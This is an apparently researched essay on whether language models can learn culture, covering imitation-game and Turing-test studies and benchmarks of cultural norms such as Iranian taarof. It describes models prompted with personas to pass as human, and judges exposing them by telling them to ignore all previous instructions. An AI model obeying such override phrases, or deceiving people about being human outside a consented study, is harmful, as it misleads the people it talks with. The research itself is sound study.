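How the people had learned also probably doesn't explain why they did better. None of them had lived through an apocalypse, and they presumably got their ideas about one from films and books. The models had read about goats, petrol and disasters too. They seem to have failed because the prompt looked so much like a famous puzzle that they gave the famous answer. Collins and Thorne describe other cases of this, which they call overshadowing. When someone asked GPT-4o about a dead cat that had spent a day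 in a box with a radioactive isotope, it put the chance of finding the cat alive at 50%, as if this were Schrödinger's thought experiment. Both mistakes suggest that a model can fail to use what it has read, which is a different problem from lacking knowledge that comes only from living among people.

Collins and Thorne conclude more broadly that models seem to get cleverer because people write down more answers, and that models fail when a new kind of question has no answer in the written record. They expected models to solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two of its publication. But a model that had become better at reasoning would solve it too, so success wouldn't show which explanation was right. Collins had already tried a version of his own in which the goats soiled the floor on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and he and Thorne say they are puzzled by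 how it did so.

### Proofs that were in no text

Mathematics provides a better test because nobody has published a solution to an open problem. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture that month. The conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. The next month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about the number of steps needed to multiply two large square tables of numbers. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), that number grows as the size of the tables to the power of 2.25, whereas many researchers had expected a power of 2. A model that only repeated the prevailing opinion in its training text would have answered 2 instead of 2.25.

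OpenAI's published solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, is a less clear case. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says the company took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, September 2026). The other results are still enough to refute the claim that models can answer only what people have already answered in writing.

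Collins and Thorne had made an exception for what they call hypernormal sciences, such as molecular biology, in which trained researchers agree so completely about methods that progress means solving large numbers of set puzzles. They saw no reason why machines shouldn't help with that. Mathematics fits in that mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. But Collins and Thorne also said that such work needs time and resources rather than creativity, which is a strange description of solving problems that had defeated experts for decades. To cover these problems, the exception would have to include some of the most inventive work people do.

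These proofs are weaker evidence about culture. A computer can check a proof without asking anyone's opinion, so a model can test many attempts. Training on problems with checkable answers also gives models experience that no book contains. No comparable program exists for checking whether a guest declined tea graciously. The host decides, and the rule itself depends on what people like the host do, so a model can't deduce it from axioms. The mathematical results show that a model can work out more than its training text contains. They also suggest that this is easiest when something other than text can correct the model's mistakes, and with customs that would usually have to be a person.

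### Placing a model among the experts

Collins and Thorne do not rule out that a machine could be in that position. They say technology is close to letting a model join a community like that of the gravitational-wave physicists and learn from its conversations, as Collins did over 45 years. They think the model would still lack the general apprenticeship in physics that each of the scientists had served, but Collins lacked it too. They would be much more worried about models learning from everybody's speech, because that would remove the boundaries between experts' discussions and everyone else's.

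This concession shifts the disagreement to whether reading can replace socialisation. Collins and Thorne leave open that a machine could be socialised but maintain that reading is no substitute. They also point out that researchers could run experiments on models' socialisation that would be unethical with people. For example, they could have one copy of a model listen to recordings of a group's meetings for a year, and have a second copy attend the same meetings, speak in them and hear the members' objections. If both copies became equally good at recognising which papers the group would ignore, overhearing would have been enough. If only the second did, the result would support Edmonds and Gershenson's premise without relying on how human brains evolved.

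## Whether a machine can pass as a member of a group

Members of a group can question a machine to test whether it passes as one of them, regardless of how it learned about the group. Sociologists ran such tests on people before anyone tried them on language models, so the machines' results can be compared with human results.

### Scoring an imitation game

In the sociologists' imitation game, a judge from a group has to tell a real member from an outsider posing as one. Segersven and Mannila's *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game* gives the example of Scots trying to tell fellow Scots from English people posing as Scottish. Times Higher Education's *The imitation game* mentions atheists posing as Christians, and straight people who have to describe coming out to their parents. The judges make up their own questions, so the researchers don't have to decide in advance what a member ought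 to know.

The judges' verdicts give a score called the identification ratio:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

Segersven and Henttonen, who ran the Finnish game, ask judges to rate their confidence from 1 to 4 and count any verdict with a rating of 1 as undecided. Suppose 20 judges play, and 12 identify the real member, 4 choose the pretender and 4 are undecided. The ratio is (12 − 4) / 20, or 0.4. If every judge were right, it would be 1. Guessing would give 0 on average, and a negative ratio means that more judges chose the pretender than the member. Different results can give the same ratio, since it is 0 both when 10 judges are confidently right and 10 confidently wrong, and when all 20 are undecided.

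### A sociologist among physicists

Collins began interviewing gravitational-wave physicists in 1972. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly all their conferences and workshops, and spent more time with them than with other sociologists. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) recalls that he could talk physics with them pretty well over dinner, although he couldn't do a calculation or help to build the apparatus.

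In Collins's first test, a physicist put seven technical questions to him and to a real gravitational-wave physicist. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven couldn't decide and two thought Collins was the physicist. With no correct guesses and two wrong ones, the identification ratio was (0 − 2) / 9, or −0.22.

By 2015 Collins was going to about one meeting a year, and he arranged a second test to see how much he had forgotten. This time nine people answered eight new questions, and markers gave each answer between 1 point ("does not know" the physics) and 4 ("knows" it), for a maximum of 32. The average totals were:

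| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The physicists rated Collins close to their own colleagues and well above the astronomers. The astronomers had some exposure to the field, the best of them through seminars, papers read for committees and popular articles, but this was evidently a poor substitute for years of conversation. The social scientists new to the subject gave everyone about the same marks. A pretender can therefore pass easily if the judges know too little, so a pass before expert judges is much stronger evidence of competence.

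Collins also marked the answers himself, and found that his knowledge was out of date. One question asked which kinds of noise a detector would avoid by being underground. He believed that the main one came from wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors. That had been right a decade earlier, but physicists had since concluded that tiny ripples in the ground were the bigger problem. Collins did not know this, so he marked the physicists' answers down.

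He also knew fewer of the people in the field than he once had, which the test didn't measure. When the first gravitational wave was detected in 2015, he kept emails from the first two days of discussion, and he knew only about 20 of the 45 people who wrote them. He estimates that he would have known 40 a few years earlier. He could follow the physics but often couldn't tell how seriously to take the person writing. A machine that passed a game made up of technical questions might lack the same knowledge, because the game wouldn't test for it.

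### Growing up in Finland

Collins shows that an adult outsider can learn to pass as a member of a group. Children of immigrants differ because they grow up in the country whose majority they try to imitate. Somali refugees came to Finland in large numbers in the 1990s, and by 2016 the country had almost 20,000 Somali speakers. According to *The Native Finns and the Finnish Somali* (2018), Somalis stood at the bottom of an ethnic hierarchy, a sign that the majority largely excluded them from its social life.

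Segersven, Arminen and Simonen (2023), in *Acculturation Among Finnish Somalis*, used the imitation game to study how fluent Finnish Somalis are in both cultures. According to Segersven and Henttonen's summary, even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to imitate majority Finns. Twenty years in a country may therefore not be enough for someone who spends little of that time with its majority. A machine embedded in society, as Edmonds held it would have to be, could likewise live in Helsinki for decades and still see mainly one part of that society.

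The two results also differ in subject. Collins had to answer questions about one branch of physics, whereas a judge trying to expose someone posing as a majority Finn can ask about anything in ordinary life. Passing as a member of a large, loosely defined group can be harder than passing as a specialist, even though more people belong to the larger group.

### Five minutes with a stranger

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026; first released in 2025) gave language models the general version of the test, in which the judge looks for a human of any kind. Each judge used a split screen to exchange short messages with a person and an AI system, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the human. The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a site that pays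 people to take part in studies. They played 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. GPT-4.5 and Llama each played with two prompts. The shorter one told the model it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. The longer one added a persona, a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The percentages below show how often judges chose the system over the real person.

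| System | Student judges | Online judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games across both groups and Llama won 56%. If every verdict is counted as decided, GPT-4.5's win rate equals an identification ratio of about −0.46, far lower than Collins's. However, Collins's judges were experts on the subject of their questions and could say they didn't know.

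A machine passes such a test when researchers fail to find a difference, but careless judges would produce the same result. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for such carelessness. Judges spotted it in about three games out of four, so they could recognise at least a bad imitation. Some of the judges it fooled said it was too sarcastic or too rude to be an AI.

A machine indistinguishable from people would have won about half its games. GPT-4.5 won more because judges compare each respondent with their idea of a person and their idea of a machine, and some real people don't fit the judges' idea of a person well. Jones and Bergen add that the human players might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had also told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

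### What the persona prompt supplied

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games, which was not significantly better than ELIZA's result. Since the persona made such a difference, one could argue that the model passed because of the researchers' knowledge of the culture rather than its own. The researchers had grown up in the culture, and had tried five prompts on seven models before choosing the best combinations.

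The shorter and longer prompts both included facts that the human players shared, such as the payment for the online study or the psychology courses then running on campus, as well as news from after the model's training. Those facts weren't enough, and the model did better when the prompt also described the kind of person it should be. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes.

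Still, a persona prompt that describes an introverted young person in a few lines doesn't specify which slang to use or when a joke would fall flat, so the model had to know that already. Telling Collins in 1971 to talk like a gravitational-wave physicist would not have helped him. The prompt is better seen as a small amount of context that selects among things the model has learned. Jones and Bergen also point out that a developer could train a model to behave this way without a prompt.

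Segersven and Henttonen dealt with the same worry in the Finnish experiment by having the model write its own instructions. They described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it for a prompt that would produce a convincing imitator. The model suggested using incomplete sentences and small hesitations, and avoiding lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly approval. The researchers used its prompt, adding only an instruction about the length of each answer. By 2026, at least one model could, when asked, describe what would make it seem human.

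### Judges who share a campus

The student judges did better than the online judges against every system in the table. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on what they had in common, for example by asking about the latest slang or where to eat on campus. If they are right, it will be harder for machines to pass in a close community than among strangers.

There is little evidence for this explanation. The students asked more questions about logic and mathematics than the online judges did, and they were more accurate with all but one of the strategies that Jones and Bergen identified, so they may simply have been better judges. Even though they shared a campus, they chose GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student 69% of the time.

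Most judges didn't examine anyone's knowledge of a community very closely. They made small talk about the respondent's day or job in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The judges who did best typed something bizarre or used a known trick for disrupting language models, such as telling the respondent to ignore all previous instructions. These methods may expose a machine, but they wouldn't distinguish a Scot from an English person, and a machine exposed this way could still know a group's customs well.

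### Fifteen minutes

Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 205 people from Prolific, who had to talk for the full fifteen minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 59.3% of its games and Llama won 55.6%, while ELIZA won 16.8%.

Both models passed, but the extra time may have helped the judges a little. Llama and ELIZA are the only systems that played both versions, and both did worse in the longer one. Llama had won 64.7% of its five-minute games against online judges, and ELIZA 27.4%. Llama's drop is small enough to be due to chance. In the shorter experiment, however, judges had also been better at spotting Llama in longer games. Comparing GPT-5's result with GPT-4.5's can't show the effect of the extra time, because the model changed along with the time limit.

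### Passing in Finnish

Before collecting their data, Segersven and Henttonen registered a prediction that a model would do worse in Finland. Much less text exists in Finnish than in English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language of much published writing. Finns also use AI a great deal, so the judges might recognise its style. The majority had also been hard to imitate, even for people who grew up among them.

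Thirty-six people finished the experiment in May 2026. Each acted as a judge while also answering another judge's questions. After every question, judges said which respondent they thought was human and why, and at the end they gave a final verdict.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Undecided | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After each question (178 judgements) | 66 | 70 | 42 | −0.02 |
| Final verdict (36 judgements) | 17 | 16 | 3 | 0.03 |

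Both ratios are almost exactly what guessing would give, so the model passed, contrary to the researchers' prediction. This makes the result stronger than if they had hoped for a pass, because they had explained why they expected the model to fail.

But with only 36 games, the true final ratio could, by the usual calculation, lie anywhere between about −0.30 and 0.36, and at the upper end about two in three judges would be right. Using the judgements made after each question narrows the range to between about −0.21 and 0.15. All the games used the same model, so they didn't test whether these judges could detect a weaker imitator such as ELIZA. The program also told the model roughly how long the other person's answer was, which removed an irrelevant clue but gave the model help that human pretenders don't usually get.

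The judges' reasons help explain why the machine passed. In one game, the judge asked what advice the respondents would give their ten-year-old selves. The first said not to worry so much about what other people think, and the second said to take up exercise sooner and buy Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge decided that the first respondent was human because the answer lacked a comma and used "mee", a colloquial form of a Finnish verb. Segersven and Henttonen give this as a typical example of reasoning that misled judges.

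Sixteen judges mentioned colloquial language, in 23 judgements altogether, and always took it as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times, which gives a ratio of −0.57 (right minus wrong, divided by the total). Their method was reasonable for detecting a human pretender, because outsiders have trouble with a group's way of talking, and language had been the most reliable clue in earlier imitation games. The judges didn't know that the model had no such trouble.

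The 58 judgements based on language had a ratio of −0.35. The 73 based on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, had a ratio of 0.14, and the 24 based on what judges knew about language models had a ratio of 0.29. Together, the 120 judgements not based on language had a ratio of about 0.13, slightly in the judges' favour. Finnish judges who stopped trusting colloquial language might therefore do better than these did. The model succeeded partly because judges had an outdated idea of what models can do, which people may revise within a year or two.

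Judges in the earlier study were looking for a human outsider and had good reason to trust their usual clues. In the later study, those clues favoured the model, so the results do not establish that ChatGPT is better at being Finnish than people who grew up in Finland. To compare the model with a human outsider properly, researchers would have to put both in front of the same judges, without saying which kind of pretender to expect.

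### Climbers and fear

A smaller group that shares an activity may have clearer criteria for membership than a nation does. In the pilot study reported in Segersven and Arminen's *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (2025), rock climbers questioned ChatGPT-4 and a fellow climber, asking whatever they thought would tell the two apart. The model passed in several areas of conversation but failed when the subject was experience, especially bodily experience. According to Segersven and Mannila, it was convincing on jargon and facts about climbing, but not on fear or the discipline of training.

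In Jones and Bergen's study, by contrast, asking about human experiences was among the judges' least effective strategies. They suggest that models can draw on all that people have written about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. The climbers may have done better because they were experts on the experience being tested, or because ChatGPT-4 was an older model. Repeating the climbing test with a current model would help to decide between these explanations.

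It would also help to know how a human who had never climbed would do. Collins's success suggests that someone who spent years talking with climbers could learn to speak convincingly about fear without climbing. If a person who had only read about climbing failed in the same way as ChatGPT-4, the model's trouble would come from a lack of contact with climbers, not from being a machine. That would be good evidence for Edmonds and Gershenson, who think such contact is what matters.

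However, their argument covers much more than fear. Knowing how fear feels on a cliff is different from knowing what climbers expect of each other, for example when one of them wants to give up halfway. The published summaries of the pilot study give no sign that the model failed at such customs.

### An experiment with the opposite result

Segersven and Henttonen mention a test in which a language model did worse. Temtsin and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could and set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the model for the human. For comparison, the researchers also had men pretend to be women, as in the parlour game from which Turing started. Participants took more than five minutes to decide in both games, and Temtsin and colleagues suspect that models have passed other tests because the judges had too little time.

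Time can't be the whole explanation. Llama and GPT-5 passed in fifteen minutes, and the Finnish games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Jones and Bergen point instead to the models, since earlier three-party tests in which judges caught the machine more than 90% of the time used older ones. The prompt could matter just as much, because GPT-4.5 failed without a persona. Some models have passed with certain instructions and others have failed, so "language models pass the Turing test" is too general a claim.

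### Short tests and the case for acculturation

All the models in these experiments were frozen, and none had grown up in a community, though developers had trained them on people's judgements as well as on text. Some still passed as human among Americans and Finns. This is consistent with Edmonds and Gershenson's claim, which was only that a compiled system would fail a prolonged test.

The results count more strongly against the claim that people or machines can learn enough to pass only by taking part in a society. ChatGPT 5.2 passed as a Finn, at least for an hour or so, without the decades of immersion that Edmonds thought even a well-read immigrant would need. Collins, who also thought a machine would have to be embedded in social life, could reply that these tests weren't demanding enough, or that training on people's judgements gave the models some of the socialization they would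 otherwise have lacked. But Segersven and Henttonen, who expected the machine to fail, used the format that Collins and his colleagues had developed for studying human groups.

An hour-long test is also more limited than it sounds. The Finnish judges asked about five questions on average, and they didn't have to decide whether to lend the respondent money or invite them to a wedding. Jones and Bergen recommend tests lasting an hour or several hours. *The Turing Test (draft)* describes a much longer one, in which a machine is somebody's pen pal for life and never gives them reason to suspect that it isn't a person.

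A version of Edmonds's long-term test lasting a few weeks would be a practical compromise. Each judge could exchange messages every day with two strangers, one of them a machine. That should be harder for a frozen model, which would have to keep up with events that its training didn't cover. Judges could also be members of a close group, such as a climbing club, and the researchers could warn them that a machine can write good slang. If the machine still passed, Edmonds and Gershenson would have to explain what decades among people would have added. If it failed, researchers would need to find out whether it had lacked the culture from the start or had lost track of the previous few weeks.

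## Knowing a norm and acting on it

Gohari Sadr and colleagues introduce their test of taarof with a taxi ride in Iran. At the end of the ride, the driver tells the passenger, "Be my guest this time," and the passenger should insist on paying. An AI system in the passenger's place could go wrong in three ways. It might not know that Iranians often make offers they expect others to decline. It might be able to explain that custom but fail to recognise the driver's offer as an example of it. Or it might recognise the custom and still politely accept, saying, "That's very kind, thank you so much!" A competent member of the culture knows the norm, recognises that it applies and acts on it, without anyone mentioning taarof.

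The models that predicted Americans' ratings of everyday behaviour showed only knowledge of the norms. In other experiments, researchers have since tried to test knowing, recognising and acting on norms separately.

### Refusing a free ride

Gohari Sadr and colleagues gave each of five models a setting in Iran, two roles and the other person's words, and asked it to reply in its role. The prompt did not mention taarof. In scenarios that called for taarof, the models gave the expected reply 34% to 42% of the time, close to the non-Iranians' score and about half the native speakers' 81.8%. Where taarof would have been out of place, the models scored 76% to 93%. A model that always accepted offers graciously would produce much the same pattern. A program that rates politeness classed 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite, but only 41.7% of them were what an Iranian would expect.

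The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text. All date from 2024, so current models may do better, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still used these results to illustrate the problem.

The changes that raised the models' low scores give some idea of what went wrong. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. Translation added no hints about how to respond, so these models must have known more about taarof than their English replies showed. Mentioning Iran in English had almost no effect on the larger models. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) found something similar across about 80 models and 13 places. Questions in the local language generally gave better access to local knowledge, though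 a model's weaker command of that language often hid the benefit.

In-context learning, with twelve worked examples in the prompt, also raised Llama 3's score from 37.2% to 57.6%. That gain is harder to interpret, because the examples may have given the model new information as well as prompting it to use what it had already learned.

### Celsius for a French user

A user called Antoine, whose phone number is 06 12 34 56 78, shows a chatbot a thermometer marked in both Fahrenheit and Celsius and asks for the temperature. His name and the format of his number suggest that he is French, so the chatbot should answer in Celsius. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) introduces CAPRI, a dataset of conversations like this one. It covers ten countries, including Brazil, Iran, Japan and the United States, and the users ask about temperature,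 distance, speed, room size or price.

Models from the Gemini, Gemma, Qwen and Llama families did two tasks. In one, they had to say where the user came from, and in the other, they had to answer the user's question, with only the unit scored. After one clue, the best model in each family named the right country about 80% of the time, and after two clues it was almost always right. The choice of unit improved much more slowly and stayed well behind, even though the prompt asked for an answer suited to the user's cultural background.

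The researchers then told the models to work out the user's background before answering. The strongest models now chose the right unit about as often as they identified the right country, although smaller models still lagged. The instruction didn't mention France or Celsius, so the models must already have had both pieces of information but not put them together.

People made the same kind of mistake. Annotators who had lived in the relevant country, playing the chatbot, chose the right unit in 91% of conversations with users from that country but in only 75% of conversations with American users. Even the 91% overstates how well such people would normally do, because the researchers had first reminded them of the country with questions about its celebrities, and had dropped annotators who got most answers wrong.

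Miao and colleagues chose units because they are standardised within a country, which makes the right answer clear. Social norms are less uniform, and a chatbot that gets one wrong may offend someone.

### Health advice and unstated norms

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models adapt health advice to norms that a user has only hinted at. It used 60 invented personas, ten each from Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese backgrounds. Each persona held some of its culture's values and rejected others, so it followed some norms and avoided others. A persona might, for example, leave decisions to elders or be reluctant to discuss reproductive health. For each persona, the model could read 18 earlier conversations that showed such habits without naming the culture. It then answered 52 questions from real health forums, for a total of 3,120 pairings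 of persona and question.

For each norm, GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation for how a good answer should account for it, then checked whether the model's answer did so. For two of the five models, the table gives the share of recommendations each one met, separately for norms the persona followed and norms it avoided.

| Information given with the question | GPT-5.2, norms followed | GPT-5.2, norms avoided | Gemini 2.5 Pro, norms followed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, norms avoided |
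|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 47.3% | 2.1% | 38.2% |
| Earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% | 4.9% | 45.3% |
| Earlier conversations, with an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% | 10.5% | 46.9% |
| The persona's norms, stated outright | 22.2% | 50.9% | 26.7% | 39.4% |

The models did far better with personas who avoided a norm, mostly because ordinary Western-style advice already suits someone who, for example, doesn't want to consult the elders. GPT-5.2 met 47.3% of the recommendations for these personas when it knew nothing about the user, and reading 18 conversations added only about four percentage points.

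The instruction to look for cues helped much less than the similar instruction in CAPRI. Even when the prompt stated the norms outright, the models met only about a quarter of the recommendations for norms the persona followed. The absolute figures are uncertain, because a sensible adviser might leave several of a patient's customs out of an answer about a rash, and because the automatic checker agreed with two human annotators only 64% and 62% of the time. But the results suggest that telling a model about a norm isn't always enough to make the model act on it.

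### Choosing the right behaviour and producing it

*The Culture Within*, by Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), found that models gave advice that matched a cultural norm much more often when the prompt stated the norm. The paper covers 9,261 situations in 75 countries. In one of them, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the host should put it aside to open later. The researchers tested fairly small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. When the prompt named the country but not the norm, the models chose the better of two options in 76% to 87% of situations, but when they had to write their own advice, it matched the norm in only 58% to 75%. When the prompt also stated the norm, the written advice matched in 93% to 96%.

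Much of this apparently large gap between knowing and acting could come from guessing. A model that knew 67% of the norms and guessed the rest with even odds would choose correctly about 84% of the time. Gemma chose correctly 83.7% of the time and wrote suitable advice 63.2% of the time, so it may have known only about two-thirds of the norms. Stating the norm also supplies any missing knowledge. Doing so probably worked better here than with the health questions because the question of what to do with the gift was directly about the norm. When a patient asks about a rash, the model has to see the connection to family decisions.

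He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, found a gap that guessing is less likely to explain. Their test covers taboos in 77 countries and territories, such as giving a green hat to a Chinese man, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. For 64% to 76% of taboos, depending on the language, GPT-4o-mini could identify the taboo when asked directly but went along with a question that implicitly assumed breaking it. A user who asks which green hat would suit a Chinese friend needs a warning, but the model tended to help choose the hat.

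Models also give up correct knowledge easily. When Arif and colleagues told models a false norm in the prompt, for example that Indonesians open gifts at once, the share of their advice that was suitable fell to between 16% and 43%. Citing a guide to local customs as the source reduced it further, to 8% or less. An Indonesian host would be very unlikely to abandon the custom because a guidebook contradicted it.

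### Why models fail

One explanation is that the models were trained on too little text about some cultures. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) suggests this as the likely reason for the taarof results. The best evidence comes from *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, in which Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four newer models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) to estimate how people in 90 societies would rate 150 scenarios. They compared the estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people in those societies. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size. They also predicted only weakly which societies were stricter about which behaviours, with correlations averaging between 0.23 and 0.33. They did best on kissing and flirting,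 which people may write about more explicitly, and badly on ordinary behaviour such as talking.

Eriksson and colleagues accept that their prompts may have failed to bring out what the models had learned. The models underestimated the differences, and prompts in local languages reduced that error by between 22% and 69%. But no model reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic, which suggests that some of the knowledge is missing.

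More text in the right language isn't enough, though. Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian, was no better at taarof than Llama 3 itself.

Another explanation is that post-training gives every model the same helpful, direct manner. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that models matched human behaviour better before post-training in almost every comparison, and that the difference grew from one generation of Qwen to the next. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that Llama and Qwen became more willing to put personal preference above a cultural norm after post-training, but the effect depended on the model family and the evidence is only correlational. Running the taarof scenarios on the same model before and after post-training would test this explanation more directly.

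Models may also lack practice with correction. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues trained Llama 3 on suitable replies, its taarof score rose from 37.2% to 59.0%. Training on pairs of suitable and unsuitable replies raised it to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' score. The model also improved where taarof was out of place, so it hadn't just learned to refuse everything. Seeing what not to say apparently helps, as it does for a newcomer whom people correct. But the model learned from a fixed set of 532 examples, without living among Iranians or seeing how anyone reacted to its replies.

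These explanations can all be partly right. Where a Persian prompt or an instruction to think about the user's background is enough, the model already knew the norm but didn't use it, and more years among people are not the only remedy. That weakens Edmonds and Gershenson's case for long acculturation. CAPRI is the clearest example, because its instruction was so general that its author needed no knowledge of any particular culture. By contrast, someone who knew taarof had to write the twelve worked examples. No reminder will help with norms that a model has never learned, such as whatever distinguishes Algerians from Saudis.

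### When the right answer is a stereotype

Most of these tests treat each country as one culture and accept only one answer as right for it. A model can then improve its score by treating every Iranian as typical, although younger Iranians are changing how they use taarof.

A model can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. In one taarof scenario, a woman offers a colleague some of her lunch, and the colleague should decline at first. GPT-4o did decline, but explained that sharing food was inappropriate in Iran, "especially given our genders". The norm in that scenario has nothing to do with gender. GPT-4o scored 43.6% when the other person was a woman and 30.9% when the other person was a man, so some of its correct answers may have come from stereotypes.

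Prompting or training a model to use its cultural knowledge can make its output less varied. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. Naming the country brought out the local knowledge, but it also made the stories that models wrote more alike and more stereotyped. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that extra training on cultural material similarly brought models' answers closer to a population's but made them less varied.

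Varadarajan and colleagues partly avoid the problem because their personas reject some of their own culture's norms, so a model can't do well by assuming that everyone follows them. *Don't Box Me In* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that keeps a weighted mixture of cultural profiles for the user and revises the weights after each message, never settling on one nationality. The profiles are still national averages on six scales, such as individualism, so the system also takes direct account of how the person is talking.

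Arif and colleagues had considerable success training models to stand by the norms they had learned and reject false ones, but warn that such a model could also dismiss a person who describes a real custom of their own community. If a woman from Isfahan says that nobody in her family refuses tea, the model should accept her account.

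## What a system loses when it stops learning

A model that passes as a Finn for an hour might still fail over a year. Edmonds and Gershenson expect a compiled system to fail a prolonged test. They expect the same of a person who keeps their old memories but can't form new ones, though they concede in a footnote that such a person might pass if the judge expected some participants to have this condition.

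The person in this comparison can't build up a history with the people they meet, and they miss changes in the wider culture. Edmonds and Gershenson discuss only the first loss, which appears sooner. A day after the memory fails, the person still knows the culture as well as anyone but has forgotten yesterday's visitor. It may take twenty years for their slang and manners to go out of date as well.

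### Three people who fall behind

Suppose a woman returns to Seoul after ten years in Canada. She remembers everyone she meets, so she can build a shared history as easily as before. But her slang is ten years old, and she may tell a joke that people stopped finding acceptable while she was away. She is still very nearly a competent member of the culture, and her friends will probably regard her as one of them, if a little quaint. Over a few months, she will learn from people's puzzled looks what has changed.

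A man leaving prison after ten years may have watched the news every day and seen people pay for the bus with their phones, but he has never done it himself with a queue behind him. He lacks practice more than information. He has also become a competent member of a different community, and some of what he learned there, such as how long to look at a stranger, may cause him trouble outside.

A choir singer who can no longer form memories still knows the old repertoire and when to joke with the conductor. The others accept most of what he does, especially as they know about his condition. But he doesn't know that two of the altos have stopped speaking to each other, or that he promised on Monday to bring the coffee. Being a competent member of a small group depends largely on knowing such things about particular people. Riding a train with strangers requires almost no knowledge of this kind,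 so he could remain a competent passenger for years after becoming an unreliable member of the choir.

By 2015 Collins, the sociologist who passed as a physicist, was no longer up to date on the physics or the people in the field, yet physicists still marked his answers almost as highly as their colleagues'. A person can evidently fall some way behind before a test reveals it.

A frozen model is like the singer between conversations. As the months pass, it becomes more like the emigrant, except that it won't catch up by itself. But because its weights are fixed, it can't lose its old habits in the way that Nima, an Iranian, lost the habit of taarof in France.

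### A machine with every reply in store

The philosopher Ned Block imagined the most extreme compiled system in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Only a finite number of hour-long typed conversations are possible, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. Programmers list all the conversations in which one side's remarks make sense, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would reply. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, the machine keeps only the conversations that match all three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

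Nobody could build this machine with ordinary matter. Block considers a rough figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations of a hundred sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He needed the machine only to be logically possible, because he wanted to show that something could converse sensibly and still have "the intelligence of a toaster". *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes his reasoning and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

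Block's machine is awkward for Edmonds and Gershenson because it learns nothing and yet handles a shared history perfectly. Suppose the judge mentions a sick brother in the third sentence. From then on, the machine chooses only among conversations in which the judge has a sick brother, and in some of them Aunt Bertha asks about him in the fortieth. Block adds that programmers could in principle prepare the machine for a test of any given length. So a compiled system doesn't have to fail a prolonged test merely because it must refer back to what someone said, since the earlier conversation can affect its reply without any change to the program.

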